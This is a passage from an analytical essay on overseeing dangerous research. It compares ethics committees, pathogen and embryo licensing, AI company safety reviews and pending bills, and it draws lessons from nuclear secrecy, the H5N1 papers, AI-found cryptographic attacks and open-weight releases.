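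How long a review takes depends on how new the question is. In September 2015 the developmental biologist Kathy Niakan applied to edit genes in human embryos at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and the HFEA agreed in February 2016. Two other groups had applied in November 2006 to make embryos by putting human DNA into animal eggs. The HFEA consulted the public before deciding whether to allow such work at all, and didn't grant the licences until January 2008. Fourteen months is a long wait for a research group, but a university committee could hardly have settled that question for the whole country.

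Licensing also depends on a legal definition, which new science can make out of date. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. In 2001 an anti-abortion group persuaded a court that embryos made by cloning, which involves no fertilisation, fell outside the Act. Higher courts reversed the decision, but the same problem has arisen with embryo models, which don't need a licence. British scientists wrote a voluntary code for them in 2024.

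### The American procedure of 2026

Besides banning federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research, the new US policy requires both local and national review of work that might lead to one of its seven listed outcomes. The US government sets out the following steps:

1. Before applying for money, the researcher decides whether the project falls into either group and attests to this in writing.
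2. If it might, the researcher and an institutional committee analyse the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest.
3. A designated official at the institution certifies the application, under penalty of law.
4. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for projects that should have been flagged. If it is considering paying for a flagged project, the researcher and the committee write a full risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
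5. A single federal body, independent of the institution, reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
6. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The plan must show how the researcher will change the experiment to avoid dangerous gain-of-function research, and a promise of good containment is not enough. This is a sensible use of a review, because a biologist can often answer the same question with a weakened strain or a harmless relative of the pathogen, and that change is much easier to make before the work starts.

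The process is weakest at the first step, because a researcher who attests that a project is harmless avoids all the later reviews unless someone at the institution or the agency notices a mistake. The federal body may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but the policy does not require it to audit any. Even if it audited the full 25%, a researcher who made four false attestations would have about a one in three chance of escaping audit on all of them (0.75<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.32). An audit would also catch a false attestation only if the auditor recognised the problem from the paperwork.

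Another weakness is that the institutional committee helps to write the risk assessment that goes to the federal body. Committee members are meant to be impartial, but people who have spent weeks improving a proposal usually want it to succeed. The ESCRO design required members of the public and experts in ethics, while the 2026 policy only encourages institutions to include people from the local community. The federal body is better balanced on paper, because its members must cover ethics, law enforcement and public health as well as biology. Their names will also be public.

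Much of this is not yet operating. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October for the federal body and 17 November for agencies' guidance to institutions, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported in August that the policy would take effect in mid-November. But Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, which includes a notice from 16 November, still described the policy as awaiting guidance from the NIH. The federal body doesn't seem to have been set up by early December either.

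The NIH suspended some scientists' grants in July 2025. According to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until the guidance is published and the review body exists. Some have waited 17 months for a review that is supposed to take three. A government should have reviewers ready before it makes work conditional on their review.

### How well committees perform

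Researchers have studied IRBs for much longer than the newer committees, and their findings are unfavorable. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported on submitting one low-risk study of health services to 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Most of the changes the boards demanded were to the wording of consent forms.

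Conflicts of interest are common too. A survey that Eric Campbell and colleagues also published in 2006 found that 36% of IRB members at American medical schools and teaching hospitals had a financial or other relationship with industry in the previous year. About 15% had seen a proposal from a company they had ties to, or from one of its competitors, and only about two-thirds of those said they never voted on such proposals.

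Both studies are twenty years old, and American rules now require a single IRB for many research projects that run at several sites. But local committees still work separately, see few unusual cases and rarely learn what others decided, all of which makes their decisions less consistent. A national body avoids much of this inconsistency, but the record of federal pathogen review shows that a vague standard can make national decisions inconsistent too.

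From 2017 until the new policy, US funding agencies had to send the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) any project that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that this wording "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). HHS therefore couldn't be sure it was seeing every project it should. GAO recommended that HHS write a standard for the phrase, but HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The 2026 policy uses different words, such as "non-trivial likelihood", but reviewers seem no more likely to agree on what those mean.

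The same audit found that the department's procedures covered the right subjects: the pathogen, the experiment and whether the precautions were adequate. But the department didn't always tell the public what the reviews had found or what researchers had done about the risks. The new federal body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should help. The NIH already expects universities to post their biosafety committees' minutes online, so outsiders can at least compare how committees treat similar work.

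None of this evidence measures the harm that reviews prevent. When a committee talks a researcher out of a dangerous experiment, nobody can count the harm it might have caused. A low rejection rate doesn't prove that a committee is useless either, because researchers drop or change projects that they expect it to refuse. Critics of review often forget that its burdens are much easier to measure than its benefits. But a committee that takes nine months to correct consent forms is probably not preventing much harm in that time.

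### Ethics review in AI research

Most AI research doesn't involve human subjects as American regulations define them, so an IRB has no reason to examine it. Researchers at Stanford University noticed the same gap that had led to the ESCRO committees, and in 2020 they began testing an Ethics and Society Review with a large AI grant programme there.

Applicants write a short statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce those risks. A panel of faculty from different disciplines reads the statement, and may ask for changes or meet the researchers. The university releases the grant only when this process is complete. The grant programme judges the proposals' scientific merit separately.

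Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the first year's results in 2021. The panel had examined 41 proposals. It most often raised concerns about harms to minority groups, failure to consult people affected by the research, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, all the researchers who responded were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Because there were so few responses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

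These results are encouraging, given how little the review requires. They show that researchers will accept a review of social risks if it is quick and comes from colleagues, which many people had doubted. But the results rely on researchers' own reports, and the people who ran the scheme also evaluated it. Nobody has checked whether the projects caused less harm. The review also depends on the university controlling the money, so a professor funded from elsewhere can avoid it.

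NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried something similar in 2020, when it told authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. Of more than 9,000 submissions, the organisers sent a small number to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. Many authors wrote vague or generic statements, and the next year the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper. By then the experiments are finished, so neither a statement nor a checklist can change them. The main benefit is probably that researchers planning their next project expect to be asked about its impact.

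### Safety teams and outside auditors

In frontier AI companies, the closest equivalent to an institutional committee is an internal safety group. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a group of senior staff reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee can reverse their decision. Internal reviewers know the models far better than any outsider could, but they depend on the people whose plans they are judging. OpenAI disbanded its best-known safety research team in 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power.

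A company can also bypass its own reviewers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board that it shared with OpenAI. The board couldn't stop the test because it hadn't heard about it. Microsoft at first denied testing the model without approval, then confirmed it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026, is meant to add outside scrutiny. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

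The companies had no deadlines until December, when they agreed a timetable with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

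Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord as telling companies to "police yourselves". That is broadly fair, although hiring an outside auditor is more than most of them had promised before. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they work to accounting standards that the audited company didn't write, and they can lose their licences or be sued if they approve false accounts. AI auditors have no such standards yet, and under this timetable companies may hire them a month before deciding what the minimum controls are.

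An audit of controls also differs from a review of a project, because an auditor could confirm that a company had followed all its procedures without considering whether its next training run should go ahead. An ESCRO committee has to decide whether each experiment should go ahead, but the accord would not require anyone outside the companies to make that decision about training runs.

### Bills that would put evaluators inside companies

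The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Members of Congress have their own proposals, and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of the three is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

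The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

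Evaluators working inside a company could review projects at the planning stage, which an auditor who visits once a year would miss. They could also see how the company actually uses its models in research, where much of the risk now arises before any release. But they may come to see things as the company does, as bank supervisors who work among bankers sometimes do. A regulator can reduce this risk by moving evaluators between companies and barring them from taking jobs at those companies for some years. It would also have to pay them enough to turn down the companies' job offers, which few governments do.

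Approval before release is a weaker form of advance review, because by then the company has paid to develop the model and may have used it internally for months. But it lets reviewers test the model itself.

### Who has to comply

These schemes differ most in whom they bind.

| Review | Who reviews | Who must comply | How it can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCRO committee | A committee at the institution | Institutions that adopt the guidelines; in California, all of them by law | Refuses approval |
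| British embryo licence | A national authority | Everyone in the country | Refuses a licence, which makes the work a crime |
| US policy of 2026 | An institutional committee, then a federal body | Researchers and institutions that take federal life-science money | The agency refuses to pay |
| Stanford's ethics review | A university panel | Applicants to participating grant programmes | The university withholds the grant |
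| White House accord | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Six companies, by their own promise | Only if the company decides to stop |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | AI developers that the law covers | The regulator blocks a dangerous model |

Under the 2026 policy, a university that takes federal money must look for potentially dangerous projects with non-federal funding and report them once a year. Companies that take no federal money don't have to do this, though ignoring the policy may affect their chances of getting federal funding later. GAO has repeatedly recommended that one federal body assess the combined risks from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the government has not acted on the recommendation.

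The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that reached the full U.S. Senate in September 2025, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law. This would make the board harder for a president to abolish than a body created by a policy document. But the board would decide only what the federal government funds, so privately funded work would still be outside its authority.

The American system of review is tied to government funding, so copying it for AI would impose an elaborate procedure on university laboratories but miss the privately funded companies training the most capable models. The British system is a much better starting point because it requires a licence for embryo research based on what the project involves, regardless of who funds it. A government could similarly require a licence for any training run above a stated amount of computing power.

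The comparison is weaker on what counts as a project. A British laboratory may run one or two licensed embryo projects at a time, each with a stated purpose. An AI company runs thousands of experiments, most of them small, and approving each one would take all of a reviewer's time. It would make more sense to review a few decisions that greatly change the risk, such as starting a very large training run, letting a new model work on the company's own research, or giving agents access to the open internet. The company could approve routine experiments itself and keep a register of them, as institutions do for ordinary stem cell work.

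### Can a review keep up?

AI developers often object that research moves too fast for committees. METR's estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. After *t* months, horizons will have grown by a factor of

g = 2<sup>t/3.6</sup>

The length of tasks that the best public model can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.8 during a 90-day review. If the best model could complete half of all 27-hour tasks when a company applied for permission, the best one at the end of the review would complete half of all 48-hour tasks. The table shows the same calculation for other periods.

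| Period | Growth in time horizons, if the trend continues |
|---|---|
| Emergency review under the US policy: 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Ordinary target under the US policy: 90 days | 1.8 times |
| Longest gap between an institution's checks: 1 year | 10 times |
| Time before most of the SAFE AI Act would start: 18 months | 32 times |
| Longest British research licence: 3 years | About 1,000 times |

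Nobody should take the last figure as a forecast, because the trend could easily break in three years. The shorter periods are more informative.

A plan to train a model of a given size on given data doesn't change during a 90-day review, so the 1.8 doesn't mean that the project becomes 1.8 times as dangerous in that time. METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, and helping someone to grow a virus is a different kind of task, so a longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into danger. The developer needn't lose 90 days of work either, since engineers can prepare data and test the training software while they wait.

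It does mean that evidence goes out of date. Suppose reviewers approve a training run because tests of the best existing model found that it couldn't attack a well-defended network. By the time they decide, someone may have a model that can. Reviewers should therefore ask what the new model will probably be able to do, and treat older models' test results as a minimum. The figure also shows why no company wants to wait alone. If two companies were level and improving at this pace, and one stopped completely for 90 days, its rival's models would end up with time horizons 1.8 times as long as its own. A law that made both wait would remove most of that disadvantage, but companies in other countries could still gain an advantage over them.

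Faster reviews would help only a little. To keep the growth during a review below 10%, reviewers would have to finish in about 15 days, which is hardly enough time to read the documents for a large training run and question the people who wrote them. The bottom half of the table shows a bigger problem. An approval that was reasonable in January may rest on badly outdated assumptions by December, even if the review took only a week.

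Reviewers could handle this by approving a project up to a stated level of model ability rather than for a fixed period. The developer would test the model at intervals during training and go back to the reviewers if the model passed that level. Biologists already have a similar duty under the 2026 pathogen policy. An AI developer can stop more easily than a virologist in one respect, because it can pause a training run, save the weights and resume later from the same point.

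## Deciding what to publish and what to release

Researchers usually want to share the results of a finished project, which may be a paper, a dataset or, in AI, a model's weights. If the results could help someone do harm, the researchers and their publisher have five main choices.

| Choice | What outsiders get | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Everything, at once | Nothing |
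| Delay | Everything, later | Somebody uses the extra time, and no rival publishes first |
| Remove details | The conclusions, but not how to repeat the work | Outsiders can't easily work out the missing part or put it back |
| Limit access | Everything, for approved people only | Somebody can approve people quickly and lawfully exclude the rest |
| Keep secret | Nothing | Everyone who knows stays quiet |

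A publisher can release withheld material later, but nobody can take back a published paper. In the 1950s, even the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that generally opposed nuclear secrecy, withheld material on the hydrogen bomb. In an interview for the magazine, the historian Alex Wellerstein said this left the editors free to publish later (D’Agostino, 2021).

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

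Szilárd had worried about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. In January 1939 he heard in New York that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on fission quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and later interviews.

A chain reaction was possible only if a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons. In February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing on this question, and that he would cable if they agreed to stop. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot-Curie's group published its finding in March that fission releases neutrons.

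The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the Physical Review the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller then talked Fermi into asking the journal to wait. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority.

On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that each paper had a date showing who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it would work.

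Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. His group needed to be first if it was to raise money for reactors. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and the French strongly doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also believed, wrongly, that an American news service had already announced the key result. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

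The second attempt at secrecy went better. In early 1940 Szilárd held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. By then Fermi and a colleague had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which determined whether carbon would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after the senior physicist at Columbia made the same request. German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilárd also persuaded a Princeton physicist to withhold a paper predicting the element later called plutonium.

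Then in June 1940 two physicists in Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, published the first step towards making plutonium. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who was setting up a voluntary review system for American journals. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a small committee and told the editors whether to print them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Bernstein's *Secrets* recounts, for example, that the team in California that discovered plutonium submitted letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

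Breit's system had several advantages. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, authors kept their claim to be first, and the fall of France had changed minds about the danger. A single group in Paris had been able to wreck the 1939 plan. By 1940 physicists already knew that fission existed, but the carbon figure suggests that the result most worth withholding is a particular one that a rival needs and may get wrong.

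Withholding papers can itself reveal information. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the Physical Review and took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility.

### Nuclear secrecy after the war

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear information secret by default in the United States. Whole categories of information are "born secret", meaning the law classifies them from the moment anyone creates them until officials release them. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, would have preferred to focus on controlling nuclear materials rather than documents.

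The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 anyway, with help from spies. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that secrecy failed to stop the spread of weapons, may even have sped up the arms race, and did damage at home. Scientists who had lobbied for civilian control of the atom faced a campaign of leaks and accusations, and officials often refused to show the scientists' lawyers the relevant evidence, supposedly to protect national security. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that most Americans never knew how large the nuclear stockpile had become, and that even scholars avoid subjects such as the president's power to order a launch because they assume too much is classified.

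The spies' information was also less useful than people tend to assume. Wellerstein says Soviet scientists used what Klaus Fuchs gave them to check their own work and to see what they were aiming for, not as a blueprint. Countries that tried to build a bomb have usually succeeded or failed for other reasons, such as cost, politics, allies and sabotage.

But secrecy can be worthwhile even if it only delays a rival. Wellerstein says the best argument for it is that it may make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, which gives diplomats more time to work. He thinks this is reasonable but hard to prove. The Soviet case can't settle the question, because a superpower with spies inside the project is about the hardest country to keep secrets from.

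Wellerstein's most useful point is that individually sensible decisions can add up to too much secrecy. Releasing almost any single technical fact would do a little good but could, at worst, help a terrorist, so a sensible official keeps it secret. After thousands of such decisions, the public can no longer follow nuclear policy. A publisher that judges each item separately, and sets no date to review what it has withheld, will probably also withhold so much that the public can't follow policy in its field.

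### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication, arguing that public facts can become dangerous when combined.

The judge agreed, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). He accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches to building one. Only five countries then had the weapon. He also didn't think the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. His main argument was the "disparity of risk" between wrongly stopping the magazine, which could be corrected later, and wrongly letting it publish, which might lead to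 nuclear war.

The injunction didn't last. Physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. After another newspaper printed a second letter, from a private citizen, the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared that November. The editors of The Progressive wrote that the article contained some technical errors, and that the attempt to suppress it had made public far more technical information than the article contained.

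Warren's argument is better than the outcome makes it look, because an irreversible disaster should count for more than a reversible mistake. But that supports an injunction only if the injunction makes the disaster less likely, and this one drew national attention to a secret that determined amateurs could work out. The argument could also justify suppressing almost any technical article, since somebody can imagine a catastrophe following from it.

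Warren gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise which facts mattered and put them together. AI models now make that sort of compiling much easier. An article that collects public facts therefore adds less than it would have in 1979, and withholding it protects less, unless the models refuse to do the compiling.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, each submitted a paper on H5N1 flu viruses that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. The US government, which had funded both groups, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what to do about the papers.

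The board's members spent five and a half weeks on the question, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In November they recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government passed this on as a request because it had no power over the journals. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that Science and Nature agreed in principle, provided that the government found a way to get the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

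No such channel existed, and building one proved very hard. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, most of them flu researchers. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, and pointed to the complexity of national and international law (The Poultry Site, *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting*, 2012). One problem was an agreement that links countries' access to flu virus samples with sharing the benefits of research on them. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress, explains that countries refused access to the results might have become less willing to share samples. Many flu researchers had already read the papers anyway.

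The board met again in March and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons. The authors had revised their papers, and the members had seen unpublished data and a classified briefing. Most members now thought the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not immediately help an attacker. They also thought knowing the mutations might help people watch for dangerous strains in the wild, and they worried about how other countries would react if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information. The dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the work, and doubted that existing flu surveillance was good enough to use its findings.

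This story is only partly a victory of openness over panic. The majority changed its mind about how dangerous the viruses were, but still said that details of a virus both lethal and airborne should not be published. The whole board repeated that a way to share sensitive results with selected people was critically needed. Redaction failed partly because nobody had built that system beforehand, and an editor cannot build one once a manuscript is finished.

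Gottron and Shea report that the editors of Nature commissioned an independent assessment, which favoured full publication, and decided that in future they would not consider removing key details from papers or restricting who could read them. Anyone who wants to limit access to a paper can therefore no longer count on the cooperation of one of the world's leading journals.

### AI papers and attacks on encryption

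Wellerstein doubts the value of secrecy because a person who learns a nuclear secret still has much to do before they can use it. He told D'Agostino that computer code is an exception, since the written code of a computer virus is already the finished technology. Some results of AI research are like that code and others are more like a physics paper, so AI papers, data and weights need separate treatment.

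Scholars of nuclear history doubt that AI developers should rely on secrecy. Hatz reports that Ord thinks key ideas would leak to rivals even from a project guarded as closely as the wartime bomb laboratory, so nobody should put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve a long lead. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organisation and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. Both arguments are stronger against keeping secrets for years than against holding back one paper for three months.

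Cryptography has provided the clearest test so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The paper reports that one researcher and a Claude model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Because nobody had deployed it yet, publishing the attack exposed no one, and it kept a weak design from becoming a standard.

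The harder case came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods based on mathematical problems about regular grids of points. The family includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The other describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which is much faster than exponential time but slower than what mathematicians usually call efficient.

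As a simplified example, suppose one method takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps to solve a problem of size *n*, and a quasi-polynomial method takes *n*<sup>log₂ n</sup>. At *n* = 1,024, the first takes 2<sup>1024</sup> steps and the second takes 2<sup>100</sup>. That is far fewer, but still far more than any single computer could carry out.

In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve and advised continuing the move to encryption that resists quantum computers. The American standards agency, NIST, said three days after publication that it remained confident in its standards.

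Publishing the attack was probably right here. It needs a powerful quantum computer, which nobody is known to have, and cryptographers need to see it to judge which designs are safe. The panel's verdict was also available almost at once, so banks and governments didn't have to rely on Anthropic's opinion of its own discovery.

In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to new encryption methods because of other, unpublished findings about cryptography already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said these findings were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Delaying publication makes sense when millions of people depend on a broken system and its makers need time to repair it. When security researchers find an ordinary software fault,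 they commonly tell the maker privately and publish after a deadline, often 90 days. Without the deadline, the maker may never fix the fault. But if a model can find an attack in 60 hours, someone else with a similar model may find it long before the deadline.

### Tiers of access to biological data

AI models for biology learn from data produced in laboratories. When the developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left viral data out of training, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small part of newly created data should not be open to everyone, and proposes sorting data into five levels.

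| Level | Data, roughly | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access, with a record of who used what |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or avoid detection | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
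| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening beforehand and the strictest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would use a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and get back only results that someone has checked. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records, although not at the scale of a large AI training run.

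This is close to the channel that NSABB wanted in 2012, and Bloomfield and colleagues have considered how such systems can fail. An independent board would write the rules, which would cover all scientists, not only those with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed date and could appeal them. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly matters most.

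The plan has two weak points. First, it covers only new data, so the large collections of virus sequences already online would stay there. Some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and if sequences turn out to be enough, the higher levels protect the wrong data. Second, Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define their own levels. They want the board to replace it with exact lists of virus families, types of data and amounts, so the scheme depends on the board producing those lists.

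### Model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights has the working model, so Wellerstein's exception for computer code fits them well.

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to release weights cautiously. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for the time, but released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two young computer scientists had already trained a model of about the same size as the full GPT-2 and published it in August. GPT-2 is feeble by today's standards, so we can infer little about the risks of releasing current models from its harmless release. But a staged release still delays access only until somebody else builds a similar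 model.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried instead to remove the dangerous part by taking cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model on 23 October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This roughly doubled the model's failure rate, but the public still got a much better hacking tool than Moonshot's previous model, which had scored only 33%. General programming skill probably explains much of the improvement, and no company will want to remove that.

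Someone could also put the missing material back. Researchers have restored part of what Evo 2's developers left out, and retraining Kimi on hacking should be easier, because texts about hacking are all over the internet. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release biological models more freely if access to the data needed to restore dangerous abilities were controlled. That might work for viruses, because producing new data takes laboratories and money, but it is much too late to restrict the data on hacking.

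One argument for open weights is that they help organisations defend themselves. A hospital or a small software company can run an open model on its own computers and search its systems for faults without showing private code to anyone. Outside researchers can look inside the model for hidden behaviour and repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult when a company can change the model or cut off access. Open weights also stop a few companies from deciding who may use a powerful technology. Nuclear history gives some reason to worry about such control, since officials after the Second World War used their control of information against scientists who criticised them.

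The main argument for restraint is that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. After an open release it can do none of this, and users can strip out the safety training. Warren's argument about the disparity of risk applies better to weights than it did to Morland's article, because nobody can assemble a frontier model from sources in a library.

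Much of the disagreement is about what a particular release adds. If equally capable open models already exist, withholding another achieves little. If the model is the first with some dangerous ability, withholding it keeps that ability from most attackers until someone trains an open equivalent, perhaps within months. Those months are valuable for hacking if defenders can use the model first to find and fix faults. They help less with biological weapons, because people can't patch their bodies the way they patch software, so a model that gave real help with a pandemic virus should stay closed for much longer. Vetted access meets some of the arguments for openness, but it doesn't address the worry about power, because the company still chooses who gets access.

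### Questions to ask in order

A journal editor, a data archive or an AI company could work through these questions before publishing:

1. **Could someone do serious harm with this?** If not, publish it in full. Most research stops here.
2. **What would publication add?** Check what is already public, what rivals are about to publish and how many people have seen the work. If the answer is "almost nothing", publish.
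3. **What would an attacker still need?** Scarce material, a quantum computer or years of laboratory skill all make publication safer. Weights and working attack code leave the least to do.
4. **Can defenders fix the problem if they hear first?** If so, tell them privately and set a publication date.
5. **Can the dangerous part come out, and how cheaply could someone restore it?** Have outsiders try to restore it before relying on the removal.
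6. **Does a working system for limited access already exist?** It needs staff, legal authority, deadlines and appeals. If it doesn't exist, hold the work back while someone builds it, or admit that the real choice is between publication and secrecy.
7. **Who outside the organisation has checked these answers?** Authors want credit and companies want customers, so neither should be the only judge.
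8. **If the work stays closed, when will someone look at it again?** Name the person and the date.

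## Controlling materials and inspecting across borders

Governments can also slow the spread of a dangerous technology by controlling what people need to build it and by inspecting one another to check compliance. Nuclear safeguards are the best-developed example. Biologists have had much less success, because a small sample of their materials can be grown into a larger one. People who want an international agreement on AI often start from the nuclear system, since training a frontier model takes many specialised chips.

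### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because getting enough of either in a form fit for weapons is the hardest part of making a bomb. Both are also fairly rare, and both give off radiation that instruments can detect. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the agency checks a state's declared sites:

1. The state reports the location and design of its nuclear sites and how much material each one holds.
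2. The operators of those sites keep accounts of everything that arrives, leaves or stays.
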